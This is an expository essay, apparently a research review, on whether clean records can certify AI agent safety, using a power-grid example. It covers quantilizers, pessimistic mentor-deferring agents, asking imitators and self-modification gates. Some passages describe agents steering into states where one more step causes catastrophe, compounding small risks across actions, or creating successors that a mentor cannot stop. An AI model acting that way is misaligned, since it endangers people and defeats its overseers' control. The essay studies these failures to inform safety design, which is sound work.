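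Repeating the same task can help show whether failures are independent accidents or the result of a fixed fault. If they are independent, the chance that two runs both succeed is the square of the chance that one does. If a fixed fault determines the outcome, both runs succeed or both fail.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. He found that the agents' success rates fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

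*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the same curve can appear even if the failure rate is constant within every task. Tasks differ in difficulty, so as time passes, a growing share of the surviving runs are on easy tasks. The survival probability in Littlewood and Strigini's formula falls more slowly than an exponential for the same reason. A long run without failures makes it more likely that the program was safe from the start, although running the program doesn't make it safer.

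Zhao also cites a finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% predicted for independent runs. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect when models attempt problems many times. As attempts increase, the chance of failing every one falls exponentially on each problem, but the average over problems falls only as a power law, because some problems are so hard that single attempts almost never succeed.

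### Rare behaviour among many queries

A language model may face billions of queries, each with a different risk. If query i produces a harmful output with probability p_i, the chance of at least one harmful output from n queries is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)···(1 − p_n).

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest p_i, which a small test will probably miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast these high probabilities. They estimated p_i for each test query, which is informative even when the model's actual output is harmless, and converted it into a score, −ln(−ln p_i). Using the ten highest scores, they fitted a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it, then extended the line to rarer queries. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch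 of statistics that deals with maxima.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts of the most dangerous query's probability of producing a specific harmful text were too low about a third of the time. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce harm. Angell and colleagues use the same theory to estimate the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds a chosen level of risk.

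Like importance sampling, these forecasts can estimate probabilities far below 3/n, but only for a harmful behaviour described in advance and a model whose output probabilities can be estimated. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, and they tested forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test.

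### Deployments without an end

If an agent runs forever with a constant independent risk per action, however small, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. For lasting safety, the risks have to shrink. Let p_t be the risk of the tth action. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the chance of surviving T independent risks is at most

e^(−(p_1 + p_2 + ··· + p_T)).

If the sum of the risks per action grows without limit, the chance of never causing a catastrophe falls to zero. If the sum is finite, the lifetime risk is at most that sum, by the union bound. For example, if the risk of action t is p_t = 0.01/t², the risks add up to about 0.016, so the agent has at least a 98% chance of never causing a catastrophe.

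If the risk of catastrophe at action t is 0.01/t, the risks have an infinite sum, so a catastrophe is guaranteed eventually. However, the sum grows so slowly that after a million actions it is only about 0.14. For a company that will replace its agent within a decade, the sum up to the agent's last action, T, matters more than whether the sum over an endless deployment is finite.

An observer who learns only from the agent's own clean record will estimate a risk per action of order 1/t after t clean actions. With a uniform prior, the estimated risk of the next action is 1/(t + 2). The record then has only about a one-in-ten chance of staying clean through each tenfold increase in the total number of actions. The estimated chance that it stays clean forever is zero unless the prior gives positive weight to perfect safety, in which case the chance is at least that weight.

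It is hard to show by testing that the risk per action shrinks quickly. Certifying that the tth action has a risk of at most 0.01/t² takes about 300t² clean samples, which is 300 million for the thousandth action alone.

### Agents that change themselves

Some agents rewrite their own prompts, tools or code, and each change they adopt is another chance for something to go wrong. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires every proposed change to pass a statistical test on fresh data. The kth test accepts a change that brings no improvement with probability at most δ/(k(k + 1)). These bounds add up to δ, so the chance of ever adopting such a change is at most δ, even if the tests aren't independent.

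*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of argument to show that the guaranteed gains from successive changes add up. In one of the paper's simulations, agents that instead relied on a quick screening adopted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs.

The required sample size grows slowly as the allowances shrink. Suppose δ is 5% and the agent must have a 90% chance of accepting a real improvement of a given size. By Wu and colleagues' formula, the thousandth test needs fewer than three times as many observations as the first. But these tests compare average scores on a bounded scale. A change can raise the average score and still introduce a catastrophe that happens once in a million uses. Ruling that out takes millions of catastrophe-free observations for each change.

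Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a gate that uses the same limited set of features to accept or reject every change. Safe and unsafe changes can have the same features. Suppose the gate's chance of accepting an unsafe change at step n falls as a power of 1/n, fast enough for the sum over all steps to be finite. Then its chances of accepting safe changes also have a finite sum, so the agent eventually stops improving. In one example, a gate that accepts only one in a million unsafe changes accepts about 87 in a million safe ones. A verifier that accepts only changes it can prove safe would accept about half of the safe ones. Wu and colleagues can avoid this limit by collecting more observations for later tests, as long as the improvements stay large enough to detect.

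### Selection compounds too

If a quantilizer chooses T actions one after another, its cap of 1/q applies to each, so it can be up to (1/q)^T times as likely as the operators to take a particular sequence of actions.

Taylor illustrated this with two identical games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, while the reference behaviour picks a number uniformly at random. If the agent quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8, both of its numbers lie between 0.875 and 1. The reference behaviour produces such a pair with probability 1/64. If all the harm comes from these pairs, the agent's expected harm is 64 times that of the reference behaviour.

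Now suppose the agent quantilizes the two games together, ranking pairs by their total. It picks at random from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which are an eighth of all pairs. An eighth of those are harmful, so the agent's expected cost is only 8 times that of the reference behaviour.

In Taylor's second example, the harm comes entirely from the pattern of trades. An AI trader buys or sells one share every minute, and under the reference behaviour a coin toss determines which. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. If the file is the code of a hostile AI, the result is a catastrophe. A trader that always follows this pattern makes each trade with probability 1, which is only twice the reference probability, but the whole sequence becomes 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

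Taylor didn't expect separate quantilization to produce that program, and it's hard to see why profitable trades would spell it out. More ordinary patterns are a bigger worry. Suppose the operators postpone a transformer's weekly maintenance half the time, at random, and the transformer explodes after 20 postponements in a row. Under the operators, the chance of postponing every week in a given 20-week stretch is about one in a million, so a record of 10,000 such decisions would almost certainly contain no explosion. Postponing is cheaper, so an agent that quantilizes each decision with q = 1/2 always postpones, and the transformer explodes in week 20.

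### Costs attached to actions or states

This problem disappears if costs are *additive*, meaning that the total harm is the sum of the harms from each action. If the operators' expected cost per decision is k, the agent's expected total over T decisions is at most Tk/q. This bound grows in proportion to T and includes the factor of 1/q only once. But additivity assumes that no harm comes from a combination of actions, which is false for both the trader and the transformer. Taylor hoped to find a weaker assumption that would allow separate quantilization but still rule out the trading disaster, but left the question open.

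Taylor's games also don't affect each other, but a decision about the grid today changes the situation tomorrow. Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to such cases using a *Markov decision process*. In this model, the world is in one of a finite number of states, and each action determines the probabilities of the next state. Each state has an unknown penalty. The agent's total penalty is a weighted average of the penalties of the states it passes through, usually with less weight on later ones.

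Kosoy's agent tries to do as well as possible under the worst set of penalties that keeps the operators' expected total within a limit. Kosoy proves that this worst case depends only on the largest ratio between how often the agent visits a state and how often the operators do. An agent that often drives the grid into a state that the operators rarely reach therefore gets a poor guarantee, even if every step along the way was ordinary. Kosoy also gives an efficient algorithm for computing the best policy.

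This solves the transformer problem if the state includes the number of postponements in a row, which requires someone to know that this count matters. The operators almost never reach 20, so an agent that puts enough weight on the worst case will avoid reaching it too.

Kosoy's approach still assumes that no harm depends on a pattern the state doesn't record. Protecting against the trading disaster would require the state to contain the entire file, which means more than 2^1,000,000 possible states. No computer could work with that many, and the limit would in effect apply to whole histories again. Kosoy also assumes that the agent knows how the world responds to its actions. If later states carry much less weight, a catastrophe late in the deployment hardly counts.

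### Choosing whole histories

The company could apply the quantilizer to whole histories instead of single actions. Suppose it obtained 100 complete, independent histories of how the operators would handle the next 10,000 decisions, perhaps from a simulator, and carried out the cheapest. No history would then be more than 100 times as likely as it would be under the operators, so the lifetime risk would be at most 100 times theirs, including the risk from patterns of actions.

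The disadvantage is that the agent saves much less money. Suppose the savings from different decisions are independent and follow a bell curve. If the agent picks from the best 1% of options for every decision, it saves an average of 2.67 standard deviations each time. Over a whole history, cheap and expensive decisions largely cancel out, so even the best 1% of histories are only slightly cheaper than average. The table compares three ways to use a 0.01-quantilizer over 10,000 decisions.

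| The agent picks from the best 1% of | Harm from single actions grows by at most | Harm from a pattern across all decisions grows by at most | Average saving per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions | 100 times | 10^20,000 times | 2.67 standard deviations |
| Shifts of 100 actions | 100 times | 10^200 times | 0.27 standard deviations |
| Whole histories | 100 times | 100 times | 0.027 standard deviations |

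The record also provides less evidence about longer histories. It contains 100 shifts of 100 decisions, so if the shifts are independent, the zero-failure bound limits the risk per shift to about 3%. Adding up 100 single-action ceilings of 0.03% gives the same figure, but the bound for shifts also covers recognizable harm from patterns within a shift. The operators' record contains only one history of 10,000 decisions, so the ceiling on the risk for a history of that length is 95%.

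A compromise is to quantilize only the few decisions that affect costs the most and imitate the operators otherwise. If the agent uses q = 0.01 for one decision a year, no history of that year becomes more than 100 times as likely as under the operators. With three such decisions a year, the limit rises to a million times.

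## Guarantees that rest on a trusted adviser

A company that can't afford to consult 100 operators about every decision could keep one on call, called a *mentor* in the literature, and have the agent ask only when it is unsure. The company wouldn't have to list the possible catastrophes, but it would have to assume that the mentor won't cause one and that the agent can tell when it needs help.

### An agent that plans for the worst

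Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an ideal agent of this kind. It starts with a large collection of *world-models*, which are programs that predict observations and rewards from the history so far. Each model has a weight, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

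1. It ranks the world-models by weight and keeps the top ones until they hold more than a share β of the total.
2. It scores each plan by the reward it would earn in the worst of the kept models, and selects the plan with the highest score.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. If this beats the best score by more than a random margin, or if the best score is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

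Let E be any event, such as "the operators' console has just started the switching sequence that shakes a generator apart". Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent probably never takes an action that makes E happen for the first time. They call this the *Probably Respecting Precedent* theorem.

The proof compares the true world with a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Their predictions match until E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed until then, and if β is high enough, the twin probably stays among the kept models throughout. Any plan that would immediately cause E then scores zero, so the agent picks another plan or, if every plan scores zero, defers to the mentor. The pessimistic agent is safe because it gives weight to this twin, whereas the ordinary Bayesian imitator failed because it had to give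 some weight to a similar one.

If the twin starts with weight w, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β)/w.

The proof also shows that the same bound holds simultaneously for every event whose twin starts with weight w or more, because all of those twins stay in the kept set if the true world's weight never falls too low.

The theorem has two main conditions. The true world must be among the agent's models, and a program must be able to check, within the time and memory limits that define the collection, whether E has happened. Otherwise the collection might not contain the twin.

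The program has to recognize the action but not the damage, so the theorem covers some hidden harm. A program can easily check whether an operator topped up a transformer with a particular fluid, even if nobody knows that the fluid is poisonous. If no operator had ever used the fluid, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably wouldn't be the first to use it. But the grid's operators have used it regularly, and the theorem doesn't protect against harm that has a precedent.

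### The price of respecting precedent

Suppose that each extra bit in an event's description halves its twin's weight, and that watching the mentor for a long time has given the true world nearly all the weight it can get. If the event takes 20 bits to describe, the twin has about a millionth of the true world's weight. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, the agent may ignore only about one part in 100 million of its total belief.

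An agent that cautious must also consider worlds in which everything ends at decision 10,001, or at decision 10,002, whatever anyone does. At each such decision, every plan scores zero, so the mentor has to act. If the reward continues, the agent rules out that world and moves on to the next. With a standard code for whole numbers, and ignoring overhead, the mentor could have to act at each of the first 200,000 decisions or more.

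Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would and that the probability of asking tends to zero. But both results hold only in the limit, and they give no figure for how long this takes. They explain that bounds on total lost reward are impossible in fully general environments, because a single step may lead into a trap.

They also argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would often outperform people, who often overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real. That seems plausible, but at 99% the theorem guarantees very little. Even for an event of only six bits, the bound on the chance of failure is 64%. An agent that the theorem makes safe may therefore be very different from one that would be useful.

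### An imitator that asks

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the same caution to models of the trusted person, or "demonstrator". Their imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. If the kept models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help.

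For example, suppose one kept model assigns 70% to action A and 30% to B, while another assigns 60% to A, 30% to B and 10% to a deadly action X. The imitator takes A 60% of the time and B 30%, never takes X, and asks the adviser the other 10% of the time.

As long as the imitator keeps the true model, it never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. If the true model starts with weight w, the imitator keeps it for the whole deployment with probability at least 1 − α/w.

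Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried this on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with 531,441 possible models, one of them correct. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit.

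The proven bounds are far looser. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and there are A possible actions, the expected sum of θ_t³ over all time is at most

A(24/w + 12)/α³.

The imitator may therefore ask infinitely often, but less and less frequently. If θ_t fell as 1/√t, for example, the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million decisions. But suppose there are only two actions, the company's record has already raised the true model's weight to one half, and the managers accept a 1% chance of losing that model, so α is 0.005. The bound is then 960 million, so the imitator could ask at every one of the first 960 million decisions without exceeding it.

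A second theorem covers events that the demonstrator would probably avoid. If the demonstrator would never cause an event, the imitator won't either, as long as the true model is among those kept. If the demonstrator would cause it with some tiny probability, the imitator's probability is also small, but the bound on it shrinks extremely slowly as the demonstrator's probability falls. With the same figures, the bound falls below 1% over 10,000 decisions only if the operators would cause the event less than once in 10^923,000 such periods. The theorem therefore helps the grid company mainly with things its operators would *never* do, and no one can tell from a clean sample whether they would never do something or would do it once in 100,000 decisions.

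Cohen, Hutter and Nanda name two weaknesses. The first is that the true demonstrator must be among the models, a requirement they call infeasible in many realistic contexts. The second is that choosing α requires estimating the true model's starting weight.

### Don't do anything I mightn't do

Cohen and colleagues showed that a KL limit relative to an ordinary Bayesian imitator can fail, and they propose using the asking imitator as the reference instead. While the true model is among those kept, the asking imitator's probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, so an agent's density ratio against the imitator is at least as large as its ratio against the demonstrator. An agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the demonstrator.

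They summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". An ordinary imitator allows an action unless it has enough evidence to rule it out, while the asking imitator rules the action out if even one of the models it has kept does.

Sometimes no policy is close to the imitator, because the kept models agree on too little. The agent must then be free to refuse to act, ideally by asking a person instead. Cohen and colleagues reported no experiments on this proposal because nobody knew how to approximate the imitator efficiently. They suggested an ensemble of models as a possible first step, but wouldn't endorse it where catastrophe is possible unless there were a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

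A KL limit would let an agent make rare actions common, even if the limit were measured relative to the real operators. A quantilizer built on the asking imitator would do better, because it could take each action at most 1/q times as often as the imitator, and therefore at most 1/q times as often as the operators. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer would need to ask only when the kept models agreed on less than 1% of the probability.

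### Learning from similar situations

The Bayesian agents need a collection of models that includes the true one, and updating a rich collection takes too much computation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on similarity between situations instead.

In their setting, each action has an unknown chance of avoiding catastrophe in the current situation. Multiplying these chances over the whole deployment gives the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance minus its own, both judged on the same sequence of situations. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe 99% of the time and the agent 95%, the regret is four percentage points. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want both the total regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as the horizon T grows.

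The agent never observes the chances themselves and learns only from what the mentor does. It can apply this knowledge elsewhere because of an assumption called *local generalization*. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance r from the current one, it loses at most L·r in safety, for some constant L.

This assumption isn't enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor about a vanishing share of decisions has regret approaching 100%, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. For example, suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. With L = 1, the wrong action causes a catastrophe about once in 40,000 times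 on average.

An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. Over a million decisions, it faces about 900,000 in the remaining sections and gets half of them wrong on average. At one catastrophe per 40,000 wrong decisions, it would cause about 11 on average and almost certainly at least one, while the mentor would cause none.

The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of limited complexity. One version requires a finite VC dimension and *smooth* situations, meaning no set of situations is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed baseline. This caps the density ratio at B = 1/σ. The other version lets an adversary choose the situations but requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure of complexity.

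The algorithm has two parts. One predicts the mentor's action by weighting candidate policies, and occasionally asks the mentor at random to check and update the weights. The other looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the predicted action. If there is none within a set distance, the agent asks the mentor. The first part keeps wrong predictions rare, and the second limits the harm from each one.

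The questions become rarer at a rate that depends on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)).

| Measurements | Questions in a million decisions | Regret | Increase in T needed to halve the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 8 times |
| 10 | 720,000 | 52% | 2 million times |

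A power grid has thousands of measurements, so the guarantee would provide almost no assurance about it unless a few of those measurements captured everything that matters.

The agent never observes the chances of catastrophe, so they can't influence what it does. The regret bound therefore holds for every pattern of risk that satisfies local generalization, including patterns nobody has described. But like the quantilizer's guarantee, the bound is relative, so an agent with zero regret could still be as dangerous as the operators. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

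### Earning reward as well as avoiding disaster

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not be useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025; published in a journal in 2026) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward. It illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). An agent can't tell them apart without outside information.

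The earlier paper compares the mentor and the agent in the same situations, so it doesn't penalize an agent for steering into a situation where even the mentor would do badly. The newer paper compares the agent's whole path with the path the mentor would have followed from the same start. Under this comparison, if the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is almost as large as it can be.

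Plaut and colleagues prove that the average regret per step and the share of decisions on which the agent asks the mentor both still approach zero, provided that copying the mentor's action has similar results in similar situations. They acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and that its guarantees barely improve with time when there are many measurements. They expect that a set of recorded decisions could help considerably, because the agent wouldn't have to ask about every kind of situation. The grid's record could therefore be useful even though it can't certify much by itself.

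*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers agents without a mentor, because a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale. Such an agent can abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. Abstaining would suit an agent that proposes optional savings, but when a line catches fire, doing nothing also has consequences.

### When the mentor can't help

A mentor may not recognize a new danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person who watches an agent and intervenes may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but would be very unlikely to carry out such a complicated sequence themselves. This is a good reason to have the mentor choose actions rather than approve the agent's. It helps against Taylor's hostile program, which takes a million precise trades to spell out. It does not help against the slow poison, because that takes only one ordinary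 order to a maintenance crew, and the operator will say yes if the agent asks whether to use the fluid.

The agent also asks the mentor in the situations where the record contains the least evidence about the mentor. The ceiling of 3 in 10,000 applies to the operators' ordinary mix of decisions. If only 100 of the recorded decisions came from situations as unusual as those in which the agent asks, the ceiling for such decisions is about 3 in 100. When the region gets its first wind farm, the record contains no comparable decisions.

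Sometimes harm is already under way when the agent asks the mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which pays 1, and tails, which pays 1/2. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer will eventually become 99% sure that the coin is biased, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice. Yet by the precedent theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't make the choice that finally convinces the observer, so the mentor probably will.

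The same thing could happen with the transformer that explodes after 20 postponed services in a row. Operators almost never postpone 20 in a row, but they do postpone half the time. If an agent postpones 19 services and then asks the operator about the next one, there is a 50% chance that the operator will postpone it and cause the explosion. The operator is no more careless than before, but the agent has created a situation in which one more postponement is enough to cause a catastrophe.

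*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor as soon as a sufficiently simple catastrophic event occurs. The mentor can then take any precaution, including shutting the agent down. The handover could limit the damage from a disaster that unfolds slowly, but it would come too late for an explosion. According to the paper, a mentor may also be unable to stop a successor that the agent has already created. The paper's guarantees require that mentors never cause the catastrophic event, even though each mentor inherits the results of others' earlier actions.

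Consultation also takes time. In all of these models, nothing changes while the mentor answers, but a relay that isolates a short circuit has to act within a fraction of a second. The company could have the mentor approve a rule in advance instead of each action, but the rule would apply in situations the mentor hadn't seen, and the company would need some other reason to trust it there. Even when decisions can wait, there may be too many for a mentor to handle. At one minute each, 100,000 questions would take about 40 weeks of full-time work.

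### Whom to trust and what counts as similar

These methods don't require a list of catastrophes, but someone still has to choose the mentor. The theorems either assume the mentor is safe or compare the agent with the mentor. The grid company's evidence about its operators consists of the clean sample and whatever it knows about their training, motives and equipment.

Someone also has to decide what counts as similar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that treated size as a simple number would violate local generalization. They reply, correctly, that a better description would place the two spots far apart, but someone would have to know about the jump, or the agent would have to detect it some other way.

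On the grid, closing breaker 14 is usually safe but would kill a repair crew working on the line. If the description of the situation leaves out the crew, the safe and deadly cases are at distance zero from each other, and no value of L makes the assumption true. The agent then finds an exact match in its memory and doesn't ask the adviser.

The agent needs to measure how far each new situation is from earlier ones, but it doesn't need to know L or have an explicit description of every situation. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and they call building one a major open problem. Plaut adds in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have studied such detection widely for tasks like image classification, but less for agents.

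In the Bayesian designs, the prior determines which unprecedented events the agent avoids. The pessimistic agent avoids such an event only if the event's twin has enough prior weight, so it may not avoid one that takes a long description in the chosen language. A clean record can't show that the language or the measure of distance is right, because it contains no case in which one of two similar-looking situations ended in disaster.

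## Combining the assumptions into one guarantee, and doubting them

The grid company faces all the obstacles at once. Its agent will behave differently from the operators, it will take many actions, and someone may think of a catastrophe only after reading the record. One certificate can cover all of this if the managers accept five assumptions:

1. *Independent draws.* The n recorded decisions are independent draws from P, which never changes.
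2. *Recognizable harm.* If any recorded decision had been catastrophic, somebody would have noticed.
3. *Short descriptions.* The catastrophe class has a description of at most k bits, in a language that the managers fixed before anyone saw the record.
4. *Bounded shift.* At every step, whatever has happened so far, the agent is at most B times as likely as P to take any given action.
5. *Single actions.* The agent takes at most T actions, and a catastrophe happens only if at least one of them is catastrophic by itself.

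Suppose the record is clean. Because harm is recognizable, the record contains no member of the catastrophe class A. The description-length bound then holds at confidence level 1 − δ for every such class at once:

P(A) ≤ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

The agent's departure from the operators can raise this by a factor of at most B for each action, and the union bound adds up the risk over T actions. The result is

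lifetime risk ≤ TB(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

Let k be 100, which leaves room for about seven words from a fixed dictionary of 10,000. Let B be 10 and T be 1,000, and suppose the managers want a lifetime risk below 1% at 95% confidence. They need

n = 1,000 × 10 × (69.3 + 3.0)/0.01,

or about 72 million clean decisions. If the world fixed the catastrophe class before the sample, as physics and the observer's standards do for a recognizable disaster, the term with k disappears and 3 million are enough. The other 69 million pay for protection against someone who chooses the class afterwards. Extra confidence is cheap by comparison, since going from 95% to 99.9% raises the 72 million only to 76 million.

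If the operators make 10,000 decisions every three months, they would need about 1,800 years to produce 72 million, or 75 years to produce 3 million. The agent would make its 1,000 decisions in nine days. With the company's 10,000 decisions, the ceiling for k = 100 and B = 10 is already 7% for a single action. At the 1% target, this record can support at most about 33 decisions, and only if the agent imitates the operators exactly and the class is fixed beforehand.

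The managers can relax some of the assumptions at a known price. If observers miss a share m of all catastrophes, independently of each other, and a share η of the agent's behaviour at each step escapes the cap B, the bound becomes

T·(B(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(n(1 − m)) + η).

At the miss rate of the radiologists who overlooked the gorilla, the company would need about 434 million decisions instead of 72 million. More data does not change the term Tη. With 1,000 actions and an η of 1 in 100,000, that term alone equals the whole 1%.

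### None can go, but others could take their place

Each assumption rules out a counterexample from earlier in the argument. For each assumption, the table lists the counterexample that returns if the managers drop it and keep the other four, and something else that could roughly replace it.

| Dropped assumption | What can go wrong | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 100 operators with lasting habits make 10,000 decisions, which amount to 100 tests | Independence between operators, with n = 100 |
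| Recognizable harm | The transformer fluid is a slow poison | A test that detects the poison early |
| Short descriptions | A saboteur wires explosives to every untouched switch | A class fixed before the sample, or a family with finite VC dimension |
| Bounded shift | The operators use only odd settings and the agent only even ones | A clean sample of the agent's own decisions |
| Single actions | The transformer explodes after 20 postponed services in a row | A clean sample of whole histories and a cap on their density ratio |

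The formula can fail badly in the transformer example. With B at 2, 10,000 clean decisions give a ceiling of 1.2% on the risk over the first 20 weeks for a class fixed beforehand, but an agent that always postpones is certain to cause the explosion.

So the five assumptions are *minimal*, in the sense that nobody can prove the guarantee from any four of them. They may not be the weakest assumptions that work, and they aren't the only ones. The replacements in the table also give valid certificates, and some kinds of knowledge, such as how the interlock is wired, make the record unnecessary. The counterexamples show that the managers need something beyond the sample, but not what it has to be.

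### Bridges and the problem of induction

Someone could object that the counterexamples only restate Hume's problem of induction in mathematical form. David Hume argued in the 18th century that all reasoning from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, and that experience can't justify this assumption without circularity. Philosophers still disagree about how to solve this problem, yet people rely on bridges. If the argument counts against the grid company's agent, it seems to count against every bridge too, and so it proves too much.

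But a clean sample has limits even if we grant everything that Hume doubted. Suppose the draws are independent, P never changes, and the agent copies the operators exactly, so that the future resembles the past perfectly. A record of 10,000 clean decisions still leaves a ceiling of 3 in 10,000, because that ceiling comes from the size of the sample.

Our trust in bridges also rests on much more than a clean record. Engineers know from studying steel in general how it bends, weakens with use and cracks, so they can predict what will happen under loads that a particular bridge has never carried. They also know roughly how large the stresses will be, because a lorry can only weigh so much, and they can test a new bridge with more weight than it will ever carry in use. The grid company can't test its agent this harshly unless it knows which decisions are the equivalent of the heaviest lorry.

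Bridge failures are also usually recoverable. In 1940, four months after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened, a wind of about 40 miles per hour twisted it until it collapsed. Its designers had not planned for that kind of motion. No person died, and engineers learned from the collapse and changed how they designed later suspension bridges. Learning about an unspecified catastrophe after it happens is reasonable if the worst case is the loss of a bridge.

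In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) answer a similar complaint about their own work on tiny risks of enormous disasters. The complaint is that nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, so caution would forbid dropping pencils. They reply that there is no plausible mechanism, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two worries cancel. With an optimizing agent there is a mechanism, because the agent favours the highest-ranked actions, which the operators may hardly ever have taken.

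The objection is still a good reply to anyone who treats the lack of a guarantee as evidence of danger. The operators have no guarantee below 3 in 10,000 either, and the company has to let somebody run the grid. A fair case against the agent has to identify an assumption that is less believable for the agent than for the people it would replace. That is easy for a 0.01-quantilizer, because B can be 100 instead of 1, but the case is much weaker against an agent that only imitates the operators and does so well. The objection is also right that nobody should insist on a guarantee against every conceivable class of events, since no bridge could meet that standard.

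### Priors are assumptions too

A Bayesian who assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and updates them on the clean record still makes the five assumptions, because the prior contains them.

Suppose the managers are initially 90% confident that the operators are perfectly safe and 9% confident that they cause a blackout once in 10,000 decisions. The remaining 1% goes to what philosophers call a *catch-all hypothesis*, which here means that something is wrong that nobody has thought of. To update, the managers need the probability of a clean record under each hypothesis. It is 100% for perfectly safe operators and 37% for operators who cause blackouts at that rate. Nobody can calculate it for the catch-all, because that hypothesis doesn't specify what is wrong.

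If the unknown problem is a hidden one, like the slow poison, the record is certain to look clean. The update then moves the three beliefs to 95.4%, 3.5% and 1.06%. The clean record makes the catch-all slightly *more* likely because it counts only against a competing hypothesis. A clean record of any length would leave the catch-all above 1%. If the managers left the catch-all out, a long enough clean record would make them nearly certain that the operators are safe. But leaving it out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which is a very strong assumption.

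Even without a catch-all, few people can state a full prior over all possible risks. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who can state only one point of their prior, a confidence of 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y. Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, finds the worst prior that fits this statement.

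Before any testing, the worst prior puts a probability of 1 − x on a risk of exactly y, and the remaining x on certain failure. The chance that the next use fails is then

x + y − xy.

An expert who is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005 can claim only that the overall probability of failure is at most about 0.0105. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% of doubt, because the worst case assumes a system that always fails. Clean tests rule out such a system, so after n of them the worst case becomes a failure probability near 1/n, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the tests could plausibly have missed it. After only 50 clean tests, the expert can claim a bound of 0.000573.

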